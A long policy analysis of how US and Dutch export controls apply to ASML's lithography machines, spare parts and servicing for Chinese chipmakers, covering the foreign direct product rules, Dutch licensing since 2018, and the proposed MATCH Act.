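Governments used to agree on most of these lists in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its members decide by consensus which goods should need a licence, and each member then puts the list into its own law. Russia is a member and can block any addition. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have had little hope of agreeing with it on new controls for chipmaking equipment.

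Each Wassenaar member decides for itself who gets a licence, so two members with identical control lists can still treat the same Chinese customer differently. China is not a member, so it has no formal say in the group's decisions and no reason to treat them as legitimate.

Friendly governments now write controls separately and copy from each other. Most of the goods in the EU's 2025 update were already on Dutch national lists. In September 2024 the United States issued controls that it described as consistent with those of its partners. This avoids the Russian veto, but governments act at different times, so a company can keep selling in one country what another has already banned.

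### How American rules apply to a machine from Veldhoven

ASML's machines contain important American parts. ASML's San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes lasers for DUV machines and light sources for EUV machines. ASML also makes modules in Wilton, Connecticut. American export rules apply to these parts when they leave the United States and continue to apply abroad.

A controlled part does not necessarily bring the finished foreign machine that contains it under American rules, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The machine has to fall under either the de minimis rule or the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR).

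Under the de minimis rule, the United States claims control over most goods going to China if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of the price. A Dutch machine that sells for $80 million and contains $12 million of such parts would fall outside the rule, because the American share is only 15%. A manufacturer can therefore take a product out of American control by replacing a few American parts with European ones.

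To prevent this, the US Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at zero for some machines. After its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), published that October, any controlled American content was enough to bring an older immersion machine under US controls if it was going to a Chinese factory for advanced processors. But the zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country has the machine on its own control list, so an ally can remove it by adopting a licence requirement of its own. Japan had already listed its immersion machines in July 2023. When the Dutch extended their list in September 2024, this American claim over ASML's older immersion machines ended too.

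The foreign-direct product rule (FDPR) does not depend on value. Its basic form, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, covers foreign goods produced directly from specified American technology or software. It also covers goods made in a foreign plant whose essential equipment was produced from such technology, and testing equipment counts as essential.

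BIS went further in December 2024. It had found that Chinese companies kept buying foreign chipmaking tools that depended on American technology somewhere in their production. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created a special FDPR for chipmaking equipment. ASML needs an American licence under it if four things are true:

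1. The machine is a type that the rule covers, such as an EUV machine or one of the best immersion machines.
2. The machine has the required link to American technology. It is enough for it to contain a chip from a factory that uses American-designed tools.
3. ASML knows, or has reason to know, that the machine is going to China or another country in the rule's destination group.
4. No exemption applies.

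The condition about chips is very broad. A factory in Taiwan might use an American etching tool to make a simple control chip. Another company puts the chip on a circuit board, and ASML installs the board in a machine in Veldhoven. The machine meets the condition, even though no American company sold ASML anything. BIS considers American tools so common in chip factories that it tells exporters to treat a single chip as a warning sign that the rule applies. Modern lithography machines are full of chips, so ASML could hardly avoid the rule by redesigning them.

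The December 2024 package also included an FDPR for particular Chinese companies, which BIS marks with "Footnote 5" on its Entity List. This rule covers more kinds of equipment, including older immersion machines. It initially applied to nine newly listed entities and seven already on the list, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). For both FDPRs, BIS added matching de minimis rules with no minimum value, which apply when the equipment contains an American chip.

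### The exemption for the Netherlands and Japan

BIS claimed control over almost every advanced chipmaking tool in the world, but then exempted many of them from its licence requirement. Under the equipment FDPR, a company needs no American licence if it ships from one of 33 listed countries, unless the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country in the destination group. The Netherlands, Japan and Germany are on the list, but South Korea and Taiwan are not. BIS justified the exemption by noting that the listed countries' governments belong to the international export control groups and have the authority to control the equipment themselves.

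A country outside the list can qualify only if it controls the same equipment and applies the same licensing policy as the United States. The 33 listed countries do not have to meet this condition, so if the Dutch government began approving sales that BIS would refuse, the exemption would still apply until BIS changed its rule.

It does have limits. An ASML subsidiary shipping an EUV machine from Taiwan to China would need an American licence unless Taiwan had equivalent controls. The Footnote 5 rule similarly covers older immersion machines that a Dutch company ships from places such as Taiwan or Singapore, as well as some transfers inside China. ASML could not pass an older immersion machine from a Chinese user to a Footnote 5 company without asking BIS, though it could move a machine from a warehouse to the factory that had ordered it.

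Some versions of the FDPR have no exemption for allies. According to Timewell (2026), a guide for Japanese exporters, Japan is exempt from the equipment and Footnote 5 rules but not from the Footnote 1 rule, which BIS created for Huawei. The Footnote 1 rule covers foreign goods that will be used to produce parts for a company marked with that footnote. SMIC makes Huawei's chips, so the rule might apply to a lithography machine at SMIC even if ASML never dealt with Huawei. The rule also requires a specific link between the machine and American technology, and a chip inside the machine is not enough. Whether ASML's machines have that link depends on the equipment, software and technical data used to make them, which outsiders cannot easily check.

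### A new EUV machine for SMIC

EUV machines are on the EU's list, so ASML would need a Dutch licence to send one to SMIC. The Dutch government blocked the first such sale in 2019 and has allowed none since. If a future cabinet approved one, the machine would meet the first three conditions of the American equipment rule, but the exemption would apply because the machine would be shipped from the Netherlands. Unless the Footnote 1 rule or some other American control covered the sale, the Dutch licence would be legally sufficient.

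Dutch approval to sell SMIC a machine probably would not be enough in practice. BIS could quickly remove the Netherlands from the list of exempt countries. Its December 2024 rule took effect the day it was announced, and companies had until the end of the month to comply with most of the changes. That would leave little time to deliver and install such a large machine. The United States could also restrict the light source, which comes from San Diego. Even a machine that arrived before the rules changed would be a risky purchase, because SMIC would need replacement parts for years.

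### An older immersion machine for a mature-chip factory

Suppose a Chinese factory that makes 28 nm chips orders an NXT:1980Di. ASML again needs a Dutch licence, this time because the machine is on the Dutch national list. But the American equipment rule does not cover this older machine. The Footnote 5 rule would matter only if a company marked with that footnote took part in the sale, and even then ASML would be exempt if it shipped from the Netherlands. The zero threshold for American content applies to factories for advanced processors, and it would not apply to this machine anyway because the Netherlands has listed it. The American rules that could still apply are mainly the ordinary 25% threshold and the Huawei rule.

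The Dutch government comes closest to deciding alone in a case like this. The judgement is difficult because the factory could use the machine to make 7 nm chips with multi-patterning. American guidance suggests what to look for. BIS tells exporters to be suspicious if a mature factory orders equipment that it does not need at its level of technology. It also treats two buildings as a single factory if a bridge or tunnel connects them and one makes advanced chips, unless it has confirmed otherwise.

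Dutch officials can ask what a machine will be used for and attach conditions to the licence, but they have less power once the machine is in China. Withdrawing the licence would not bring the machine back. They could still refuse licences for parts and software if they learned that the factory had changed what it was making.

ASML would not need a licence under the Dutch list for a still older immersion machine with an overlay above 2.40 nm. But the Dual-Use Regulation lets governments require one for unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

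### A spare laser for an installed machine

The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and an ASML engineer has to replace them. ChinaTalk reports that the new laser usually comes from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton.

If Cymer ships a laser from San Diego directly to a Chinese factory, the United States can treat it as an ordinary American export without using the FDPR. The exemption for allies does not apply because it covers foreign-made equipment. Whether Cymer needs an American licence depends on the laser, the factory and the chips made there. This Dutch export licence is not required because the laser never enters the Netherlands.

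If the laser goes through a warehouse in Veldhoven, American rules still treat it as an American product. ASML may also need a Dutch licence, depending on whether the laser counts as a part specially designed for a listed machine. This is unclear if the laser also fits machines outside the list. Japanese law would govern the export of a laser from Gigaphoton, and Japan has the same exemption from the American equipment rules as the Netherlands.

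The United States may therefore have more formal control over the laser than the Dutch government does, even though ASML owns Cymer and sends the engineer. But a Chinese engineer on ASML's staff could fit a Dutch or German part without any American product changing hands. This helps explain why, as ChinaTalk describes, ASML still services advanced machines in Chinese factories while American toolmakers cannot service theirs.

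The line is not exact, because repairs also use software and technical information. ASML warns in its advertisements for field engineers in China that the job involves technology covered by American export rules. BIS also applies the same rules to a machine and to a software key that lets the customer keep using it. If a machine is under American rules and its owner is later added to the Entity List, the next key may need a licence even though the first did not. BIS warns companies not to service a controlled machine if they have reason to think it reached the customer without a required licence, including one from another government. American enforcement therefore relies partly on the Dutch having made and recorded their own decisions.

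### Whether the United States needs Dutch consent

The Dutch licence is arguably almost irrelevant, because the United States already has a rule covering anything that contains a suitable chip, and ASML is exempt only because the United States chose to exempt it. If the Dutch loosened their controls, BIS could remove the exemption. The MATCH Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require BIS to act.

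ASML would have strong reasons to obey. ChinaTalk notes that the United States could fine a company that broke the rules, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. ASML has factories in the United States and cannot easily replace Cymer. One EUV machine brings in about half a percent of the sales ASML expects this year, so the company would be foolish to risk the rest of its business for a single illegal sale to SMIC.

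A common argument is that American export rules need Dutch enforcement. American officials cannot search a warehouse in Veldhoven or demand documents from Dutch Customs. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) also depends on what the exporter knows about the customer, and much of the evidence for that is in ASML's contracts and service records in the Netherlands, which the Dutch government can obtain under its own law. Without Dutch help, the United States would have to rely on intelligence, ASML's cooperation, or records it could obtain through ASML's American subsidiaries.

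A hostile Dutch government could go further and order ASML to ignore the American rules. European governments did something similar in 1982. When the Reagan administration tried to stop American companies and their European subsidiaries from working on a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments ordered the companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk points out that the comparison is imperfect, because European leaders thought the pipeline served their national security, while the sales at stake now matter mostly to particular companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments have also tacitly let the United States use the FDPR against smuggling in other countries.

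American threats are also weakened because cutting ASML off from American parts would disrupt the supply of EUV machines to TSMC, Intel and Samsung, companies the United States depends on for its own advanced chips. The United States could instead fine ASML or restrict only the parts meant for Chinese customers, but even these measures would work better if ASML and the Dutch government helped to identify where the parts were going.

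The United States needs Dutch help more for some ASML sales and services than for others. An EUV machine is huge, has very few possible buyers and needs an American light source, so the United States could probably stop a sale to SMIC by itself. The sale of an older immersion machine would be harder to stop, since BIS would first have to extend its rules and then show what a factory that supposedly makes only mature chips was doing with it. Small parts, software and repair visits are even harder to track from abroad. If the Dutch government stopped checking them, the United States might still have the legal power to object but could easily find out too late.

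## What counts as loosening, and what the Dutch have done since 2018

The United States would struggle to track older machines, parts and repairs by itself, so even a small, hard-to-see loosening of Dutch controls could do harm. It helps to know what loosening would look like, and whether anyone outside the government would notice, before asking whether the Netherlands can be pressured into it.

### Five forms of loosening

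Loosening here means giving Chinese chipmakers more than they had before. The Dutch government could do this in five ways, which the table lists starting with the most open.

| Form | Example | Where an outsider could see it | Likely time to notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repealing a rule | Taking the NXT:1980Di off the Dutch list | The official gazette | Days |
| Granting more licences | Approving machines for a factory that the ministry used to refuse | ASML's sales to China, Chinese customs data | Months |
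| Permitting more servicing | Licensing more spare parts for SMIC's 7 nm lines | Industry sources, since there are few published figures | Months or years |
| Failing to update the list | Leaving a newly important tool uncontrolled | A comparison of the Dutch and American lists | Months |
| Enforcing weakly | Checking fewer shipments and end users | Court cases, leaks and investigative journalism | Years, if ever |

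A minister who wanted to repeal a rule would have to publish the change in the Staatscourant, the Dutch official gazette, so outsiders would find out quickly but might get no warning. The September 2024 amendment took effect the day after publication. The November 2025 amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), appeared on 24 November but applied retroactively from 15 November. Readers could also mistake a published change for loosening. The November 2025 amendment deleted the best immersion machines from the Dutch list, but the EU had just added them to its own.

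More generous licensing would be much harder to detect. In a March 2023 letter to the lower house of parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), the foreign trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said officials consider three goals when judging applications: preventing undesirable uses such as weapons, avoiding strategic dependence on other countries, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. A more lenient minister could argue that Chinese sales pay for ASML's research and so preserve Dutch leadership, and could approve more machines without changing the rules. The ministry expected only about 25 applications a year for all the equipment on its 2023 and 2024 lists, so deciding a few of them differently could matter a great deal.

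Official figures give little information about those decisions. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the Dutch current-affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025) that it had granted 740 dual-use licences for China in the five years to October 2025, but it would not say how many it had refused. The total covers every kind of dual-use product and includes licences for Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. One licence can cover several shipments.

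The public figures may not even include ASML's machines. In January 2025 Reuters reported that the government had left most of the company's Chinese sales out of its published data since September 2023, and that the ministry had confirmed this. But in August 2025 the ministry told Nieuwsuur that its monthly lists of licences were complete, including those for China. The practice may have changed between the two statements. If the ministry had left out only goods on the Dutch national list, the better immersion machines should have reappeared in the data when they moved to the EU list in November 2025.

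The other evidence on machine sales is indirect. ASML publishes its sales to China but does not break them down by type of machine, as Reuters noted. Chinese customs data can show how many lithography machines arrived and what they cost, but not their overlay. An increase might reflect looser licensing or Chinese factories buying more of the dry machines that need no licence.

Servicing is even harder to track. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024), a set of written answers to an MP, then trade minister Reinette Klever confirmed that it also requires a licence. But when other MPs asked in *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)* (2024) how many licences for parts were active for China and how many would soon expire, the minister refused to say. ASML's quarterly figure for servicing and upgrades covers all its customers worldwide. The ministry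 could therefore grant licences more generously for SMIC's most advanced factories for a long time before anyone could prove it.

Failing to update the list is a debatable case of loosening, since the government does nothing. If Chinese engineers learned to make advanced chips with immersion machines too imprecise to be on the Dutch list, an unchanged list would restrict China less than before. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs reasoned similarly in 2024, when it extended the list because older machines could also matter for advanced chips. But if every gap counted as loosening, critics could accuse the government of it whenever somebody found a new use for an old tool. It seems fairer to count inaction only when the government knew about the problem and had time to respond.

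### Weak enforcement and uncontrolled parts

Enforcement depends partly on the exporters. In October 2025, 41 companies held 55 "global" licences for China, which cover repeated shipments and often several customers. Officials usually check the customers in advance. But some global licences name no customers, and the exporter then does part of the checking under an approved compliance programme. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that these licences exclude military customers. Customs inspects individual shipments according to risk and periodically audits companies that hold global licences. It could do fewer of these checks without any change to a published rule or figure.

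Nieuwsuur's investigation shows how hard it is to tell weak enforcement from narrow rules. The programme concluded that in 2024 ASML had supplied five Chinese customers with links to the defence industry. One, an institute of the state electronics group CETC that does research for radar and satellites, received a part for adjusting a chipmaking machine. Another was a subsidiary of SMIC. ASML told Nieuwsuur (2025) that the items were older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence. It also argued that a supplier cannot judge which Chinese chipmakers threaten national security, and that governments must decide.

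The ministry did not dispute that such parts might be essential to a machine, but said that some are so widely available that controlling them would achieve nothing. If the parts were generic, ASML broke no rule and Customs missed no violation, but a Chinese military institute still got help with a lithography machine.

Nieuwsuur also reported that a quantum research academy in Shenzhen had received a DUV machine, and concluded that the ministry must have licensed it. But dry DUV machines are not on the list, so the machine may not have needed a licence. The ministry refused to discuss the case.

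A gap in EU law makes it harder to control exports to military customers in China. Exporters normally need permission to send even unlisted goods to a country under an arms embargo if they know the goods are for military use. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but it is only a political declaration and does not meet the Dual-Use Regulation's definition of an arms embargo. Dutch companies therefore have no duty to report a military use of unlisted goods in China, although the ministry says many do so anyway. They must still report suspected links to weapons of mass destruction.

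### American requests and Dutch decisions

The record since 2018 includes several American requests that the Dutch government has never confirmed. The table shows the delay from each American request to the date the Dutch rule took effect. Where no request is public, the delay is counted from the closest American rule, although the American and Dutch lists do not match exactly.

| American request or rule | Dutch decision | Delay | Dutch official evidence |
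| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018–2019: pressure to stop an EUV sale | 2019: no renewal of ASML's licence | About a year | No published decision |
| June 2022: reported request for a DUV ban. October 2022: broad American controls | January 2023: understanding with the US and Japan. September 2023: licences for the best immersion machines | 15 months from the request, 11 from the American rules | Letter of March 2023 and gazette of June 2023 |
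| Late 2023: reported request to cancel deliveries | By January 2024: partial withdrawal of a licence | Unknown | Minister declined to confirm |
| October 2023: American control of older immersion machines | September 2024: licences for the same machines | 11 months | Gazette of September 2024 |
| December 2024: wider American rule on foreign chipmaking tools | April 2025: licences for more measuring, cleaning and deposition tools, and for software | 4 months | Gazette of January 2025 |
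| No known request | November 2025: transfer of the best immersion machines to the EU list | None | Gazette of November 2025 |
| April 2026: MATCH Act introduced | Objections, and apparently no new controls | Unresolved | Answers to parliament in May 2026 |

The EUV decision is the most important one and among the worst documented. ASML had received a licence for a Chinese order in 2018, and the government let it lapse. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, attributes the block to pressure from the first Trump administration. The closest thing to official confirmation is an exchange from November 2022, when Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament, asked about a reported American request for a DUV ban on top of the existing ban on EUV exports. Schreinemacher (2022), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over de nieuwe Amerikaanse wet*,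 did not correct the reference to an existing EUV ban.

Dassen had asked about a meeting on 1 June 2022, at which the American deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, reportedly asked for the DUV ban. Schreinemacher refused to say what they had discussed because the conversation was confidential. In the letter of March 2023, the minister wrote only that talks with international partners had confirmed the need for new controls, and did not mention the January understanding with the United States and Japan. The government presented the rules as its own. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) described them as neutral between countries and based on the special responsibility that comes with the Dutch position in the industry.

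Dick Schoof, a later prime minister, was more open about the pressure. Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) quotes him as saying that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard". He expected the same from Donald Trump and described the Netherlands and the United States as aligned on China.

The partial withdrawal of ASML's licence around the end of 2023 affected two DUV models bound for China, according to Gore-Langton. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (2024), the next trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, would not discuss the withdrawal or say whether the Americans had asked for it. He did confirm that the ministry can revise an earlier assessment, and that it had granted a few licences for advanced chipmaking equipment to China since September 2023. The new rule therefore did not begin as a ban,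 and the ministry seems to have become stricter within four months.

The September 2024 extension changed who decided on ASML's export licenses more than it changed what ASML could sell. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains that the company would now apply for licenses to ship its NXT:1970i and 1980i machines from the Dutch government instead of the American one. Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reports that ASML expected no effect on its earnings. The Dutch rule was formally broader, since the American one had applied only to certain advanced factories. But the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that the measure was not an export ban.

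The 2025 extension went beyond lithography machines. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs added tools that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on a patterned wafer, tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, and software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks. These additions particularly hinder multi-patterning, which depends on measuring and correcting overlay errors.

None of these amendments seems to have reversed an earlier control in any important way. The Netherlands did remove one entry in September 2024, which covered equipment for making EUV pellicles, the thin films that protect masks from dust. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs had included the entry in 2023, and the explanatory note to the 2024 list does not mention its removal. Another control may cover the equipment, which is of little use to a country without EUV machines.

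### How long the alignment gap lasted

The alignment gap is the difference at a given date between what the United States forbids its firms to do and what an ally forbids its own. This definition is hard to apply to lithography because no American company competes with ASML. The best substitute is to compare the date when the Dutch government began to control a type of equipment with the date when the United States began to control it or asked the Dutch to do so.

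By that measure, the gap for the best immersion machines lasted about 11 months after the American rules of October 2022. The gap for the older machines also lasted about 11 months, but the United States covered part of it with its own controls on deliveries to advanced factories. The 2025 extension came four months after the American rule of December 2024. The Dutch government became faster at adopting new lists, but three cases are weak evidence of a trend.

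American toolmakers have been unable to service advanced Chinese factories since October 2022, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even for machines they can no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk. This gap was still open in 2026. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's licences for spare parts in China expire. Klever neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that requiring a licence does not mean the ministry will refuse it. In October 2025 the ministry would not tell Nieuwsuur whether it was preparing a new rule on servicing.

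The two governments also apply different standards to the same goods, which a comparison of their control lists doesn't show. Under the MATCH Act, officials would refuse licences by default. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), Sjoerdsma defended the Dutch practice of judging each application on its merits.

The United States has sometimes restricted exports later than the Netherlands. Dassen argued in parliament that American companies could keep selling advanced etching equipment to China after the Dutch had stopped EUV exports there at American request. He said the United States restricted that equipment in October 2022 only after Dutch companies had pressed for equal treatment. Klever would not discuss the negotiations but agreed that a level playing field mattered. If Dassen is right, the Netherlands gave up EUV sales to China about three years before American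 firms gave up comparable sales, which helps explain why Dutch politicians resent the charge that their country is always late.

### What ASML sold to China in the meantime

ASML earned €27 billion in China over the three years before June 2026, or between 26% and 36% of its revenue, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). That averages €9 billion a year while the Dutch rules kept getting tighter. ASML expects China's share of revenue to fall from 33% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026, but 20% of total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion is still about €9 billion. The share is falling mainly because sales to other countries are growing fast.

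These sums show that the controls have not closed the Chinese market to ASML, but not how much the controlled trade was worth, because they include servicing and dry machines as well as immersion machines. The Dutch government never said the controls would close that market, and Klever told the Tweede Kamer that the rules were meant to control exports rather than restrict them.

The delays gave Chinese chipmakers time to buy. Schreinemacher announced the first DUV controls in March 2023, almost six months before they took effect, and a customer that expects to lose access has an obvious reason to order early. China imported an average of 45 DUV machines a year between 2021 and 2024, and at that rate about 41 would arrive during an 11-month delay. The harm to the denial strategy was smaller than that total implies, since many of those machines were dry and some of the immersion machines went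 to factories that make only older chips. But each machine capable of making advanced chips that arrived during a delay can stay in use for years.

The ministry brought the 2024 extension into force a day after publication. Its stated reason was to limit the disadvantages for industry, but the short notice also left no time for a rush of orders. For the 2025 extension, it gave companies two and a half months to prepare.

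### The allegation that an EUV machine reached China

In June 2026 the dispute shifted from Dutch policy to ASML's conduct. Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senior ASML executives in several meetings that an EUV machine might be operating in China. If so, it would be the most serious known failure of the controls, even though the Dutch government had not changed any rule.

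In a statement to Reuters, ASML denied the allegation and said it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). ASML also argued that nobody could move or operate a machine so large and so dependent on servicing without the company knowing.

The US government has published no evidence. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Anonymous senior officials said they had signs that ASML was not acting in good faith and mentioned exports of EUV-related equipment, but declined to share their evidence because it was sensitive. Gore-Langton notes that the United States had raised similar suspicions before without supporting them.

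The Dutch government answered cautiously. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's internal note *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026) described the Bloomberg article as a report of rumours. A week later, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that the authorities act when there is reason to, and that there was none at the time. The minister would not say whether the United States had shared any information, and agreed that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not determine Dutch export controls.

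On this evidence, it seems unlikely that a complete, working ASML EUV machine reached China. ASML makes few of them and knows its customers, and a working machine would need a steady supply of parts. It is more plausible that some EUV components reached China, since the builders of the Chinese EUV prototype reportedly used second-hand parts. ASML's denial covers only what the company itself shipped to China, so it could be true even if a middleman resold parts that ASML had delivered elsewhere. In that case, better tracking of used equipment in several countries would help, but stricter Dutch licensing of new machines would do little.

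### Whether slow tightening is a strength or a weakness

The optimistic reading of this record is that Dutch controls are hard to reverse. The government has kept EUV machines from China for seven years and has tightened its other rules several times, although China has supplied around a third of ASML's revenue. Five ministers and state secretaries have signed or defended these controls since 2022, so the policy has survived several changes of office. Klever also told the Tweede Kamer that security is decisive in licensing and that the commercial consequences of individual decisions play no part.

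Seven years without a major reversal is only limited evidence that the Dutch controls will last. Even if the chance of a reversal were 10% each year, the Netherlands would have almost a 50% chance of getting through seven years without one. The United States was also usually asking for more controls during this period, so the record is of little use for predicting how the Dutch would behave if Washington lost interest or China applied much more pressure. And the record is more useful for ruling out a repeal, which would appear in the gazette, than for ruling out a change such as a more generous policy on spare parts, which might have left no public trace.

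Critics see the slow Dutch tightening as the weakness, since China does not need the Dutch to repeal anything if it can buy machines during every delay and keep them running afterwards. The servicing gap strongly supports this view, because it has lasted longer than any other gap and benefits factories that already make advanced chips. But a government that tightens controls too slowly would not necessarily give way under pressure. The delays are evidence that the denial strategy has gaps, which is a different problem from the sudden Dutch retreat predicted in the fragility argument.

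The timing suggests that Dutch policy depends on American policy. ChinaTalk reports that the United States has not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024, and the last big Dutch extension came in January 2025. That might be a coincidence, since the Dutch say they act on their own assessment of the risks. But if Dutch policy does depend on American policy, Dutch controls are more likely to stagnate when the United States stops leading than to collapse under Chinese pressure. In 2026 Congress began to push for much stricter rules, and so far the Netherlands has neither adopted them nor visibly relaxed its own.

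## The MATCH Act and the cost of forcing an ally

The MATCH Act would have American officials ask the Netherlands and other allies to ban a wide range of sales and repairs, and impose American rules on the allies' companies if the allies refused. By 9 December 2026 it was close to passing. If it works as its supporters hope, the Netherlands could no longer release a machine to China just by changing its mind, and the argument that the controls are fragile would be much weaker. But the law could also lead the Dutch to withdraw the help that American export rules depend on.

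### Persuasion, compensation and compulsion

A government can persuade an ally to change its policy, for example by sharing intelligence about what SMIC makes with ASML's machines. It can compensate the ally for the cost of changing. It can also compel the ally, either by penalizing refusal or by taking the decision away from it.

Suppose the Dutch government thinks a ban would cost the country €5 billion and values the security benefit at €2 billion. To change its decision, an ally would have to persuade it that the benefit is worth more than €5 billion, offer compensation worth more than €3 billion, or threaten to make refusal cost more than €3 billion. Any of these could produce the same ban, but the method would affect how long it lasts. If the government is persuaded, it will keep the ban for its own reasons. If it is paid, it may drop the ban when the payments stop, and if it is threatened,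 it has a reason to loosen its controls as soon as it stops believing the threat.

Most real cases combine requests with pressure. The Dutch extended their controls in 2024 after American requests, but the United States had already claimed control over the same machines and gave up the claim only when the Dutch listed them.

The MATCH Act also fits the definition of economic coercion that people usually apply to China, since it threatens harm to ASML to change Dutch policy. Its supporters would answer that the United States is only setting conditions on the use of its own technology. That answer is more convincing for a machine with an American light source than for one whose only link to the United States is a chip made with American tools.

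### What the original House bill required

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. It sets a timetable that starts on the day it becomes law:

1. The head of BIS and the Secretary of State immediately begin asking allied governments to adopt matching controls.
2. Within 60 days, they list the equipment and factories that the controls should cover.
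3. Within 90 days, they tell Congress which allies have not yet agreed and what incentives might help.
4. Within 150 days, they either certify that all the allies that make such equipment have adopted the controls, or name the ones that have not.
5. If they cannot certify every ally, they issue rules that apply American controls to exports from the ones they named.

The controls consist of two overlapping bans. The country-wide ban covers tools that China cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Within China, only the foreign owners of existing factories could buy these tools. The ban has to include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay. A Chinese factory that makes 28 nm chips could therefore no longer order an NXT:1980Di, even if it could prove it would never make more advanced chips.

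The second ban covers particular customers, namely Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips and any factory connected with SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker. A factory stays covered even if one of these companies has sold it. These customers could not receive anything that the United States can bring under its export rules, including foreign products that contain a chip made with American technology. This would probably cut off many generic parts that Chinese chipmakers can now buy without a licence.

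Officials would also have to refuse permission for servicing at these factories. The bill defines servicing to include installation, software updates, remote troubleshooting, training and advice on good maintenance practice. Under this definition, ASML's engineers could hardly do anything useful for SMIC. The servicing rule also covers companies from allies that cooperate. If Japan adopted the controls and the Netherlands did not, the American restrictions on servicing would still apply to Japanese companies.

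If an ally refused, officials could control its machines by applying the FDPR or a similar rule, restricting the American parts inside them, or both. They could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only if the ally was taking concrete steps towards controls at least as strict as the American ones. They would also have to tell Congress what they had done to stop China from stockpiling machines during the delay.

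Under another provision of the MATCH Act, the United States can lift its own rules for an ally's exports if that ally adopts the controls. If officials later find that the ally has materially weakened its controls, they must restore the American rules within 60 days. If the Netherlands did this, the law would therefore require an American ban, whereas today BIS could choose to do nothing.

### How Congress changed the bill

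The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April, sponsored by the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Andy Kim, among others. It has the same deadlines but emphasizes diplomacy more. It describes an agreement reached with "positive incentives" as the most sustainable route to alignment. Officials would judge each ally separately. Before imposing American rules, they would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would harm national security.

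The Senate bill is harsher in one respect, because it has no expiry date. It lets officials exempt some tools once Chinese companies can meet 75% of demand with products that foreign chipmakers would be equally willing to use. But it always covers immersion DUV machines, so the ban on them would continue even if China no longer needed ASML.

Baumgartner rewrote the House bill twice. The first rewrite, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), went to the Foreign Affairs Committee in April. The second, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was a June proposal to add the measure to the annual defence bill.

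| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House rewrites, April and June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline to list equipment and factories | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for banned sales | Refused | Refused | Refused unless the applicant can overcome a presumption of denial |
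| Servicing of listed factories | Refused | Refused | Licence required, but the standard is unclear |
| Immersion DUV | All machines, by name | All machines, by name | Covered through entries in the American control list |
| Chinese chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if American controls already applied to them |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

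The most important concession is probably on servicing. The rewrites require a licence for repairs at listed factories but do not require officials to refuse it. They call for officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean that the presumption of denial for sales also applies to servicing, or only that the United States and its allies must treat applicants alike. A lenient administration could use that ambiguity to let ASML keep many machines in China running.

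The rewrites also removed Huawei and Hua Hong from the list of named customers, although any of their factories that made advanced chips would still be covered. The rewrites no longer name immersion machines, but the control-list entries they cite include one for lithography machines, and officials would have to ignore one of that entry's technical limits. The rewrites therefore probably still cover immersion machines regardless of overlay.

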